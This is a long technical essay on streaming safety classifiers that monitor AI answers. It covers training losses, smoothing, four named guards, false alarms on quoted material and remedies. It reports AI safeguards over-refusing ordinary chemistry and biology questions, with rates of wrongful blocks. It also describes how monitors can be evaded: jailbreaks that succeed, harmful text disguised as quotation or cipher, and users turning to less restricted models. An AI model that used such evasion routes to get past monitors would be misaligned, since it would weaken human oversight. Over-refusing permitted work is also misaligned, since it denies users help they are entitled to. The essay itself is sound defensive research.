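Deciding before the answer is complete is less of a problem under a policy that judges content without regard to its source. If the policy forbids a usable method for making sarin wherever it comes from, a citation at the end of the paragraph doesn't change the right verdict, so the classifier loses nothing by deciding early. Later words matter more under policies where the framing changes the label, such as those on hate speech or false medical claims. Whether the classifier should flag a quotation at all is a separate question.

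Word order can also make a streaming classifier more sensitive to a passage's source than it appears. The phrase "according to an army manual" can affect every later score if it comes before the passage, but if it comes after, it can't change the scores already given. An operator can test for this by moving the attribution from the start of a paragraph to the end and comparing the highest scores.

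Training cannot solve the problem when the same quotation opens one answer that endorses it and another that condemns it, because the classifier receives identical text with opposite labels. The operator can instruct the assistant to introduce every quotation before giving it, or can withhold each paragraph until it is complete. At 50 tokens per second, a withheld 120-token paragraph would take 2.4 seconds to appear. The streaming studies discussed here used chat answers, so they did not measure either remedy on cited text.

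### Learning from one label per answer

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system is a language model with an added output that gives a logit, z, after each token. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the complete answer is harmful. For an answer of T tokens, they minimised

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_n), summed over n = 1, 2, …, T.

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_n is the predicted probability of harm after n tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln p_n for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_n) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than an uncertain one. L_NTP, the usual loss for predicting the next token, is a regulariser that discourages the model from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

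The simplest choice for p_n is σ(z_n), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit into a probability. But this treats the predictions as if a later low score could undo an earlier high one. Suppose a harmless five-token answer gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the answer at the third token, so the low scores after it would have no effect.

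Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually to the cumulative maximum, the highest probability so far. The five values become 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the total cross-entropy rises from 1.99 to 3.94. This roughly doubles the penalty for the false alarm, which better reflects the false alarm's effect in use. They found that this change improved performance.

Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. They blended the two choices:

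p_n = (1 − ω) · σ(z_n) + ω · max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_n)).

The weight ω begins at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

Harmless openings are still a problem. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph about the Tokyo attack, then one gives the method and the other describes the trial. At each token of the shared paragraph, the combined loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. If both endings are equally common, 0.5 is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will end, but it is a poor description of the paragraph, which contains nothing harmful.

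### Smoothing the scores

The 2026 probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained for Anthropic deals with brief spikes and harmless openings separately. To reduce spikes, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of the latest M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

They set M to 16. Suppose a window contains fifteen tokens with a logit of −4 and one token, perhaps the name of a poison, with a logit of 8. That token alone would have a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average logit is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. Suppose another window contains a 12-token quotation with a logit of 3 at each token and four other tokens at −4. The average is (36 − 16)/16 = 1.25, which gives a probability of about 0.78. The sustained evidence in the quotation produces a higher average than the isolated token does, even though each token in the quotation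 has a lower logit.

The smoothing also delays detection. With these scores and a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the quotation at its tenth token and would never flag a quotation of nine tokens or fewer. It can therefore miss a short but crucial detail. For example, if five tokens giving a reagent and a temperature each scored 6, averaging them with eleven tokens at −4 would give only −0.875.

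When running the trained probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the sliding window with an exponential moving average, in which each token's influence fades gradually. The system then stores only one running value instead of the last 16 scores. They didn't try this average during training, so the probe runs with slightly different smoothing than it was trained with.

### Why a harmless opening costs almost nothing

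To avoid penalising harmless openings, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the loss towards the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ).

Both sums start at token M, when the first window is full. The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how concentrated they are on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

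For example, suppose the probe's averaged logit is −4 at 100 positions in an answer and 3 at another 20. The probe has done well if those 20 positions contain a hazardous passage, but it has raised a false alarm if the answer is harmless. The table compares the resulting losses with those from equal weights.

| | Answer is harmful | Answer is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.36 | 0.52 |
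| Softmax weights, τ = 1 | 0.07 | 3.03 |

Equal weights penalize the probe more for correctly scoring the opening as harmless than for the false alarm. Softmax weights give the 100 low-scoring positions less than 0.5% of the total, so the probe incurs little penalty for scoring the opening low and a large one for the false alarm. The false alarm should carry a large penalty when one flag ends the answer.

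In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The final design, which reads every layer of the model, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

That figure may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if much of the harmful answer had already appeared. They also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. The attacks came from people trying to extract forbidden information in chat, so applying the result to retrieved passages is an inference.

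### How four streaming guards find harmful tokens

A token-level classifier ideally learns from examples labeled with the point where the harm begins, but such labels are expensive and people often disagree about them. Four recent guards use different substitutes.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method for locating the first unsafe token in an answer labelled unsafe or controversial. Several language models write possible continuations of each prefix of the answer. A prefix passes the first test if the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard flags at least 85% of the completed answers. A larger model then judges the prefix without guessing what comes next, because a harmless opening may still tend to lead to harmful continuations. The first token whose prefix passes both tests becomes the boundary, and every later token gets the answer's label. Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained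 on these labels and flags an answer after two consecutive unsafe tokens.

Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 questions and answers, for their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). They had a language model label each sentence, then marked the content words in harmful sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. This method takes little effort but is crude, because it marks "water" as harmful when the word appears in a harmful instruction. SCM stops an answer after k harmful tokens, even if they are not consecutive.

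During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and an extra loss keeps the two judgements consistent:

L_logic = −ln(1 − H + H · C),

where H is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and C is the highest probability for any of its tokens. If H is 0.9 and C is only 0.2, the loss is about 1.27. The token scorer has to find at least one harmful token in an answer that the other scorer considers harmful. The developers remove the whole-answer scorer before use.

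In *Kelp* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues train a guard without token labels. The guard reads the answering model's internal activations and keeps a small memory that it updates as evidence accumulates. It learns to score the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and the last ten according to the answer's label. Training also penalizes frequent changes in the score and any fall in the predicted harm. The method assumes that once an answer has become harmful, later text can't make it safe.

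That assumption suits a ban on usable weapons methods but works poorly for answers with late disclaimers. Suppose an answer quotes hate speech and then condemns it. If the answer is labelled "harmless", Kelp's training pushes down the score of the quotation itself. If it is labelled "harmful", the condemnation can't bring the score back down. Kelp also starts its memory from a summary of everything the answering model received. In a search assistant, this would include the retrieved passages and perhaps their sources, so Kelp may not be blind to where the text came from.

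Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that a guard model trained on complete answers already contains the information needed to judge individual tokens. They extract it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j, they take its highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe examples and calculate

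s_j = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

Fang and colleagues keep the features with the highest s_j, typically 32. At each token, they multiply the activation of each selected feature by its s_j and add up the results. The system stops the answer when the total exceeds a threshold. They call the method "training-free" in the sense that it involves no training on safety labels, but they did train a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3Guard for the main version. They argue that public autoencoders built for the underlying language model also work.

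### Accuracy in chat tests

Qwen3Guard is slightly less accurate when it scores answers in progress. On the Qwen Team's seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter version's average F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.1 when it streamed, with the better mode chosen for each set. On long reasoning traces, the streaming model scored almost the same as the full-answer model.

Li, Sheng and colleagues report a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, of 97.5% for the largest SCM. Its false-positive rate was 2.3%, compared with 36.8% for a classifier of the same size that treated every fragment as a complete answer, so training on fragments clearly helps. But the test answers came from the same collection as the training data, and only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm followed a harmless question. SCM's input includes the question as well as the answer,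 so its training covered few cases like the student's.

A classifier that scores well on complete answers can still do poorly while an answer is being written. Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp with and without its special training loss on chat answers to questions from the WildGuard dataset. Without that loss, F1 was 84.3% when only the last token's verdict counted, but 50.9% when any flagged token could stop the answer. With the loss, the two figures were 84.6% and 83.3%. On another dataset, the version without the loss did equally well under both rules, so the size of this problem depends on the data.

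Fang and colleagues compared all four guards on three sets of chat responses. The table gives the guards' F1 scores as percentages. The last column, which averages only BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, is not in the original comparison.

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average of three | Average without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
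| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 82.7 |
| SCM 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 81.9 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 82.8 |

NExT-Guard's seven-point lead comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets, the guards' scores are too close to rank, because each score has a margin of error of two to three points. Fang and colleagues chose the features using examples from public safety benchmarks. If these included data labelled like SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard may have adapted to that dataset's definition of harm, much as other guard models improved when Mo and colleagues trained them on a matching policy.

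### How soon the guards stop an answer

To measure Qwen3Guard-Stream's timing, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer, and the Qwen Team discarded cases where they disagreed. In about 86% of 813 ordinary answers, the first token the model flagged was in the marked sentence. In about 66.8% of 569 examples that also contained reasoning, the model detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens, apparently counted from where that content began. Reasoning traces are closer in length to research reports than chat answers are, but they have no citations and are much less formal.

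SCM stops harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens. It catches about half of them in the first 10% and more than 80% in the first 30%. A low average doesn't by itself show that a classifier works well, since one that stopped every answer at the first word would have an average of nearly zero. The right moment to stop depends on where the harm begins.

Fang and colleagues checked this with 300 responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate and people had marked the first unsafe token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM both tended to stop before the marked token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to keywords. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the marked ones, but this doesn't prove that it stopped each answer at the right place, because early stops in some answers could offset late stops in others.

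This seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's 86%, but some early stops could still have fallen within the marked sentence, and the two groups used different examples. Premature stops are a particular concern for a search assistant because an account of an attack may name the poison, the victims and the delivery method long before it gives any technical detail, if it gives any. SCM is also sensitive to words such as "however", which can introduce harmful advice after a warning but in a cited answer often just introduce a second source.

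Li, Wu and colleagues report that Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds of computing time per token. This figure does not measure how many harmful tokens appear before a flag. In one test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, but the researchers replaced every flagged response with a refusal before scoring it. The 2.0% therefore excludes any text from flagged responses that the user would already have seen.

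### How length multiplies false alarms

A long answer gives the classifier more opportunities to make a mistake. If each window has a false-positive rate of q and an answer contains m independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

Suppose the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.01% for each 100-token window. A 300-token chat answer has three windows, so its false-positive rate is 0.03%. A 5,000-token research report has 50 windows and a rate of 0.5%, almost seventeen times as high. To keep the report's rate at 0.03%, the operator would have to lower the rate per window to about 0.0006%, and the classifier would then probably miss more hazardous passages.

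The windows in a real answer are not independent. A report on chemical weapons uses the same vocabulary throughout, so a classifier that wrongly flags one part is likely to flag others. If all the windows in an answer always received the same verdict, the false-positive rate per answer would stay at 0.01% at any length. In practice it would probably fall between 0.01% and the rate for independent windows.

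A lower overall rate can hide a severe problem for certain users. Suppose 1% of reports are about chemistry and have a false-positive rate of 1% per window, while all other reports have none. The average is still 0.01% per window, and the classifier wrongly stops about 0.4% of 5,000-token reports, slightly fewer than in the independent case. But every report it stops is about chemistry, and it stops 39% of chemistry reports of that length. It would stop only 3% of chemistry reports that were 300 tokens long.

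The rule for combining scores also matters, because SCM counts harmful tokens over the whole answer and isolated mistakes add up. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 0.2% of tokens, independently, and stops at the fifth. It would stop about 0.04% of harmless 300-token answers and 97% of harmless 5,000-token ones. A rule that requires two consecutive marked tokens, like Qwen3Guard-Stream's, would stop about 0.1% of the shorter answers and 2% of the longer ones. Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the second rule would stop more harmless answers than this in practice, but a count that never resets is still unsuitable for long reports. An operator could limit the count to the latest few hundred tokens.

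A classifier with a sliding window makes a new decision at almost every token. With M = 16, a 5,000-token report has 4,985 full windows, but neighbouring windows share 15 tokens, so there are far fewer than 4,985 independent chances of error. The simplest way to find the actual false-positive rate is to run the classifier on complete, harmless reports and count how many it stops.

The published tests offer little help with this. FineHarm's harmful answers average about 416 words and its harmless answers to harmless questions about 248, so a classifier trained on such data could learn to associate length with harm. Li, Sheng and colleagues limited SCM's input to 4,096 tokens, and Li, Wu and colleagues used the same limit for Kelp. A 5,000-token report would exceed that limit even without its question and documents.

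### Long inputs

Retrieved passages also make the answering model's input much longer, which can weaken a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes for misuse in offensive cybersecurity on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and adaptive attacks. Existing designs had difficulty with the shift from short inputs to long ones.

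New probe designs handled longer inputs, but performing well across all the changed conditions also required training on varied data. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing the probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy with little computation. Google has used these findings in the probes that protect Gemini. The tests covered long inputs in general, so applying the results to retrieved passages is an inference. The tests also did not measure how false alarms accumulate over a long output.

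Length can also cause the opposite error. In the *LongGuard* tests, guard models missed much more harmful text when harmless text surrounded it. A classifier that rereads a whole report may overlook one dangerous paragraph, while one that scores each token may stop the report because of one mistaken score. Scoring paragraphs separately would limit how much harmless text surrounds a dangerous passage, but it could miss a method spread over several sections. An operator could run a streaming classifier while the report is being written, then check the full report before the user can download or share it.

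### What remains on the screen

When a classifier stops an answer, the interface must still handle the text it has already shown. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest refusing, regenerating the answer or switching to another model. Li, Wu and colleagues also mention masking the flagged text.

If the classifier stops a cited answer partway through, leaving the unfinished text in place is risky. Sources listed at the end would never appear, so the user couldn't use them to check the claims. Stopping can also make an answer more harmful. If the assistant writes that some websites recommend drinking bleach for an infection, and the classifier stops it before the next sentence says that this is poisonous, the user sees only the false advice. Cutting the answer back to the last complete paragraph and explaining that a safety check interrupted it would avoid most such fragments, though the user may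 already have read the deleted text.

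## False alarms on quoted public material

A classifier can also block a cited answer because of words the assistant only quotes. For example, an answer that quotes a sect leader's call for murder reports a call to violence without making one, but a classifier that responds only to the words may flag it.

Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention. People use words to say something in their own voice, and mention them when they quote someone or discuss the words themselves. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "Dan said 'Bananas'" mentions it. They trace the discussion to the logicians Alfred Tarski in 1931 and W. V. Quine in 1940.

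### What quotation marks can settle

Some text does harm through what its author expresses. A slur insults its target, and a threat frightens because the speaker may carry it out. A writer who quotes either one to condemn it is expressing something different, but the quotation can still do some of the harm. People disagree about whether a writer should ever repeat certain slurs in full.

Other text is harmful because of what readers can do with it. A working method for making sarin is just as usable when it is quoted, even with an introduction such as "police found these notes in the laboratory". False claims are somewhere in between, since quoting one informs readers if a correction follows but may mislead them otherwise.

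An operator can test which kind of harm is involved by imagining the passage without its quotation marks and attribution. If removing them would change the danger to readers, the classifier needs to recognise that the passage is being quoted. Otherwise, it should judge the detail in the passage and ignore the framing. The table applies this test to five kinds of public material that a search assistant might quote.

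| Material | What the attribution changes | What stays hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| News report quoting an extremist | A call to violence becomes a record of what he said | Bomb-making steps, or contact details for recruiters |
| Court judgment | Threats and insults become evidence | A poisoning method detailed enough to repeat, or a victim's address |
| Toxicology reference | Very little | Advice on giving a poison without detection |
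| History of chemical weapons | Orders and propaganda become historical evidence | Quantities, reaction conditions and the order of steps |
| Software vulnerability notice | Very little | Working attack code, especially before users have installed the fix |

The toxicology reference and the vulnerability notice are mostly harmless even though they state dangerous facts directly, so text doesn't have to be a quotation to be acceptable. A nurse needs to know the lethal dose of a drug, and a system administrator needs to know which versions of a program are open to attack. A classifier that treated quoted text as safe and asserted text as dangerous would block both documents and pass a quoted nerve-agent recipe.

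The false alarm rate on such material also depends on the policy. The violence category in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers depictions of violence as well as instructions for it, so an accurate news report of a massacre could fall under it. The same report should pass under a policy limited to usable weapons methods.

### The 2024 test on counterspeech

Gligorić and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this problem for language models, although in 2018 other researchers had listed quoted insults among the false alarms of toxicity filters. Gligorić's team studied counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or false posts and often repeat the words they object to. In 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

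The researchers asked GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 to decide whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language and, in a separate task, whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged fewer replies as harmful: 8.9% of those to hate speech and 10.2% of those to misinformation.

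GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use and 4.5% of the others. This suggests the confusion contributes to the false alarms, though some replies may be hard to judge on both tasks. Older classifiers did worse. One trained to detect fake news flagged 97.9% of the replies that corrected misinformation, so it was probably reacting to the subject.

Quotation marks did not reduce false alarms. GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. For replies to hate speech, the figures were 28.6% and 7.2%, but the percentages imply that only seven of these replies had quotation marks, so the difference could be chance. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the original language is severe. The severe language may therefore have caused the extra flags.

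GPT-4's judgments of replies to misinformation also varied with tone. It more often passed replies that used strong words such as "fake" and "lying", and more often flagged those that used words such as "mRNA", "vaccine" and "please". A search assistant usually attributes claims in neutral terms and seldom accuses anyone of lying, so its answers may resemble the replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged.

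The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through its prompt. The table shows the share of replies it wrongly flagged and the share of harmful posts it caught.

| Prompt | Hate speech: replies flagged | Hate speech: posts caught | Misinformation: replies flagged | Misinformation: posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Instruction about use and mention | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
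| Worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed most of the false alarms but lowered detection by about 2.4 percentage points. The reasoning takes time, which makes it hard to use on an answer the user is already reading. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people can present harmful speech as a quotation to hide their own intent.

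The test used short online replies about hate speech and misinformation, so applying its results to long cited answers is an inference. The remedy doesn't carry over to weapons instructions, because a classifier trained to allow text that is only mentioned might also allow quoted instructions.

### How newer classifiers handle mentions

Recent guard models still sometimes confuse mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its model occasionally flagged harmless prompts about family gatherings or romantic interest for this reason. It also describes many of the model's apparent false alarms as defensible, because the benchmark's own labels were debatable. These examples were prompts, so they are only weak evidence about false alarms on answers.

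A commercial text-safety service did much better on harmless text. *SITO* (2026) tested it on deliberately difficult examples, and it flagged 1.3% of the harmless English texts and none of the educational ones. But it missed more than a third of the messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm, compared with 4.9% of the messages from perpetrators. The test did not use the service's special settings for such reports.

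Whether a missed report counts as an error depends on the product. A platform that relies on bystanders to report bullying needs its classifier to flag their messages, while a search assistant summarising a news story about bullying needs its classifier to let the story through. A guard model built for one may therefore be badly suited to the other, even if its overall accuracy is high.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) found a similar imbalance with much simpler classifiers that were not language models. The test had 72 messages in mixed Hindi and English that used a slur as an insult and 72 that condemned the same slurs. The researchers masked the slur itself, so the classifiers could separate the two groups only by cues such as "don't say". The best classifier passed all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults. A few cue words were enough to eliminate false alarms in this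 small set, but anyone could add the same words to an insult.

### Why chemists see more false alarms

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which target weapons methods, raise more false alarms because of an answer's subject than because of quotation. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while its chemical-weapons successor added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also tested the successor on 1,000 chemistry conversations, sampled from those Claude had identified in WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic.

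The false alarm rate was even higher on harder chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, the set of graduate-level problems. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. Among classifiers equally able to catch jailbreaks, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions.

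An answer that cites research papers probably resembles a GPQA problem more than an ordinary chat, so a classifier on a search assistant for chemists could have a high false-alarm rate, though nobody has measured this.

The 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't settle the question for researchers either, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much more often its probe flags harmless scientific requests. The second classifier can overrule the probe only if it is confident enough. For example, if the probe scores an answer 2 and the threshold is 0, the second classifier must score it below about −2.4 for the answer to pass.

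As with long reports, a low average can hide a high rate among chemists. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about chemistry, that the classifiers wrongly block 3.4% of those, and that they wrongly block 0.35% of all others. The overall rate is then

0.01 × 3.4% + 0.99 × 0.35% ≈ 0.38%.

Halving the false alarms in chemistry would lower the overall rate only to about 0.36%. A random sample of 5,000 conversations, the number that Sharma and colleagues used for ordinary traffic, would include about 50 on chemistry. The classifiers would block one or two of those, too few for an operator to tell from the sample alone whether false alarms are a problem for chemists.

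If errors are independent, a chemist who asks 20 questions a day has a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block each day at these rates, compared with about 7% for other users. In practice, a chemist who studies one toxic compound may have nearly every question blocked, while a colleague who studies plastics has none blocked. False alarms also increase with answer length, so anyone who requests long reports faces more wrongful blocks.

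Results for general-purpose guard models also depend on which harmless material a test uses. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared how often guard models blocked harmful and harmless prompts. For one text guard, the gap between the two rates was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless prompts and 22 with deliberately difficult ones. For another, the gap was 80 points with ordinary prompts and 71 with difficult ones. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat therefore can't predict the rate on toxicology references or vulnerability notices.

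### How many flags are correct

When hazardous answers are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 answers. If h is the share of answers that are hazardous, R the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

hR / (hR + (1 − h)F).

The table applies this to a million answers, assuming that 1 in 10,000 is hazardous and that the classifier catches 95% of those. All the inputs are illustrative.

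| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |

The two rates are based on Anthropic's published refusal figures, which are not quite the same as false-positive rates. The share of hazardous answers is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 answer in 1,000 were hazardous, about 66% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one.

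A classifier may still be worth using even if most of the answers it withholds are harmless. At the lower false-positive rate, the operator withholds about five harmless answers for every hazardous one it stops. That may be acceptable for keeping nerve-agent methods out of circulation, but not for blocking rude words. At the higher rate, the operator withholds 40 harmless answers for every hazardous one. At either rate, a single flag is weak evidence about the user, and an operator shouldn't suspend someone's account because of it.

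### Blocked scientific work in 2026

Complaints about overcautious safeguards became prominent with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist claims that the safeguards at launch blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology could plausibly lead the model to refuse everything. The post is an opinion piece and gives no measured rates.

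Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, although it doesn't show how many were false positives. If the remaining rules also cover answers drawn from retrieved pages, some toxicology references could still trigger them.

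Other cases are hard to classify even with more information. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's biological safety classifiers flagged the request, and Claude refused. The user, who was affiliated with a military research institute, tried to reach less restricted models.

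According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It closed the accounts because the work was sensitive and the users had tried to conceal it. A content-only classifier would have had only the text of the application, which might be identical whether it came from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. The text alone cannot show whether a flag was a false alarm, because that also depends on whether the policy forbids such research for everyone or only for people with bad intentions.

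These accounts concern biologists and students who asked a model for help, and none involves a journalist or a historian. It is unclear from the accounts whether the blocked answers drew on retrieved documents.

### Filters that match published text

A search assistant's filter may also block a quotation, whatever its subject, because it matches a published source. The filter compares the answer with an index of known texts and blocks it if they share a run of words longer than a set limit. With a limit of, say, 50 words, it would pass nearly all the short echoes that Gligorić and colleagues found in counterspeech, but it would block an answer that quoted two paragraphs of a novel.

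Matching can't establish whether the assistant had permission to quote. A filter whose index included court judgments would block an exact quotation from one, even where anyone may copy it freely. Matching also penalises accuracy, because it blocks exact copies but lets through loose rewrites that introduce errors. Neither result depends on whether the passage is dangerous, since rewording a usable method leaves it usable.

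Qwen3Guard has a copyright category for the unauthorised reproduction of novels, scripts, lyrics and similar works. The guard model assigns this category from the text alone. When the Qwen Team tested how well it identified the type of harm, it did well on most categories but poorly on copyright, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. More examples might not help much, because the text doesn't show who owns it.

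An operator that needs a copyright filter should keep it separate from the safety classifier and record which one blocked each answer. Otherwise copyright blocks would inflate the safety classifier's apparent false-positive rate, and users would not know whether to shorten a quotation or drop the subject.

### Listing what is allowed

The best-tested remedy is the list of permitted topics in Anthropic's constitutions. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers with and without synthetic examples from that list, keeping a general pool of harmless text both times. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. The list can help catch attacks because a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text can use a stricter threshold without raising more false alarms.

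The list by Sharma and colleagues covers harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, which a classifier for chemical weapons should ignore. Removing any of the three reduced performance, especially for the output classifier. The list permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" but has no entry for histories, court records or quotations. The operator of a search assistant could add accounts of attacks and trials that leave out production details. Preliminary experiments suggest that the operator could also find topics the classifier wrongly blocks, add them to the list and retrain.

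Written rules can also create false alarms. Sharma and colleagues prompted an ordinary Claude model to act as an output classifier for comparison, and told it to flag any answer that used a cipher, regardless of the message. An article on the history of codebreaking would break this rule if it quoted an intercepted telegram in cipher. An exception for quoted ciphers would prevent this false alarm, but attackers could then present their own coded messages as quotations.

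### Training on quotations

General pools of harmless chat may contain few quotations of dangerous material, so an operator could add some. The Qwen Team trained its guard model on matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to react to the word "make". For cited answers, a more useful pair would share a dangerous subject but differ in level of detail, such as two histories of sarin production, only one of which includes the method.

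The labels have to reflect the type of harm. A slur should get opposite labels depending on whether it is quoted or used as an insult, but a nerve-agent method should be labeled hazardous with or without quotation marks. Otherwise, the classifier will learn to allow hazardous content whenever it appears in quotation marks.

Training examples close to the boundary can also make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues left the "benign" examples from their automated red-teaming out of the training data because they were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. Quotations from a chemical-weapons history could cause the same problem unless people with some knowledge of chemistry check the labels. Cunningham and colleagues list targeted synthetic examples as future work, and neither team reports training on quotations from retrieved pages.

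### A middle label

An operator could also use a label between "safe" and "unsafe", such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", for quotations that are acceptable in some products but not in others. The evidence that this reduces false alarms on answers is weak. On the responses in XSTest, the benchmark for exaggerated caution, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 93.7 without the label. With it, F1 was still 93.7 when controversial answers counted as safe, and fell to 91.6 when they counted as unsafe. The label helped on reasoning traces, where counting controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) raised F1 from 77.1 to 82.5.

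The label can also vary between runs on the same text. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) describes a case in which a model reasoned about a request to spread fake news and then refused it. Qwen3Guard labelled the same reasoning "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. This is only one example, but it closely resembles the quotation problem because the reasoning discussed a harmful act without assisting it. An operator can avoid the randomness by always taking the most probable label, which here would be "safe", but the underlying uncertainty would remain, and a small change in wording might change the label of a borderline quotation.

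### Removing only the flagged passage

If the classifier scores each token, the system could remove only the flagged passage. The student would then lose one quotation to a false alarm instead of a whole account of the Tokyo attack. If the system put a visible note in the passage's place and kept the citation, readers would know that something was missing and where it came from. But a link to a page with a usable method would partly defeat the purpose of removing the passage.

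Cutting out the harmful part works best for slurs and personal details, which are short and easy to locate. A procedure is harder to cut out, because the surrounding sentences may let a reader reconstruct the missing step. The scores may also fail to show where the harmful passage begins and ends. Anthropic's probe, for example, averages its scores over neighbouring tokens and learns from labels for whole exchanges, so a high score at one token shows only roughly where the hazard is.

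Removing flagged text can leave a false claim uncorrected, just as stopping an answer early can. For example, the classifier might flag a correction because it repeats the claim's words. The system would have to check the shortened answer again before showing it.

### Human review

Human reviewers can read the whole answer and its sources, but they are too slow to approve answers while users wait. In the base-rate example, a million answers would produce about 595 flags at the lower false-positive rate and 3,895 at the higher one. At three minutes per flag, review would take about 30 or 195 hours. A toxicology answer might take much longer and require a specialist.

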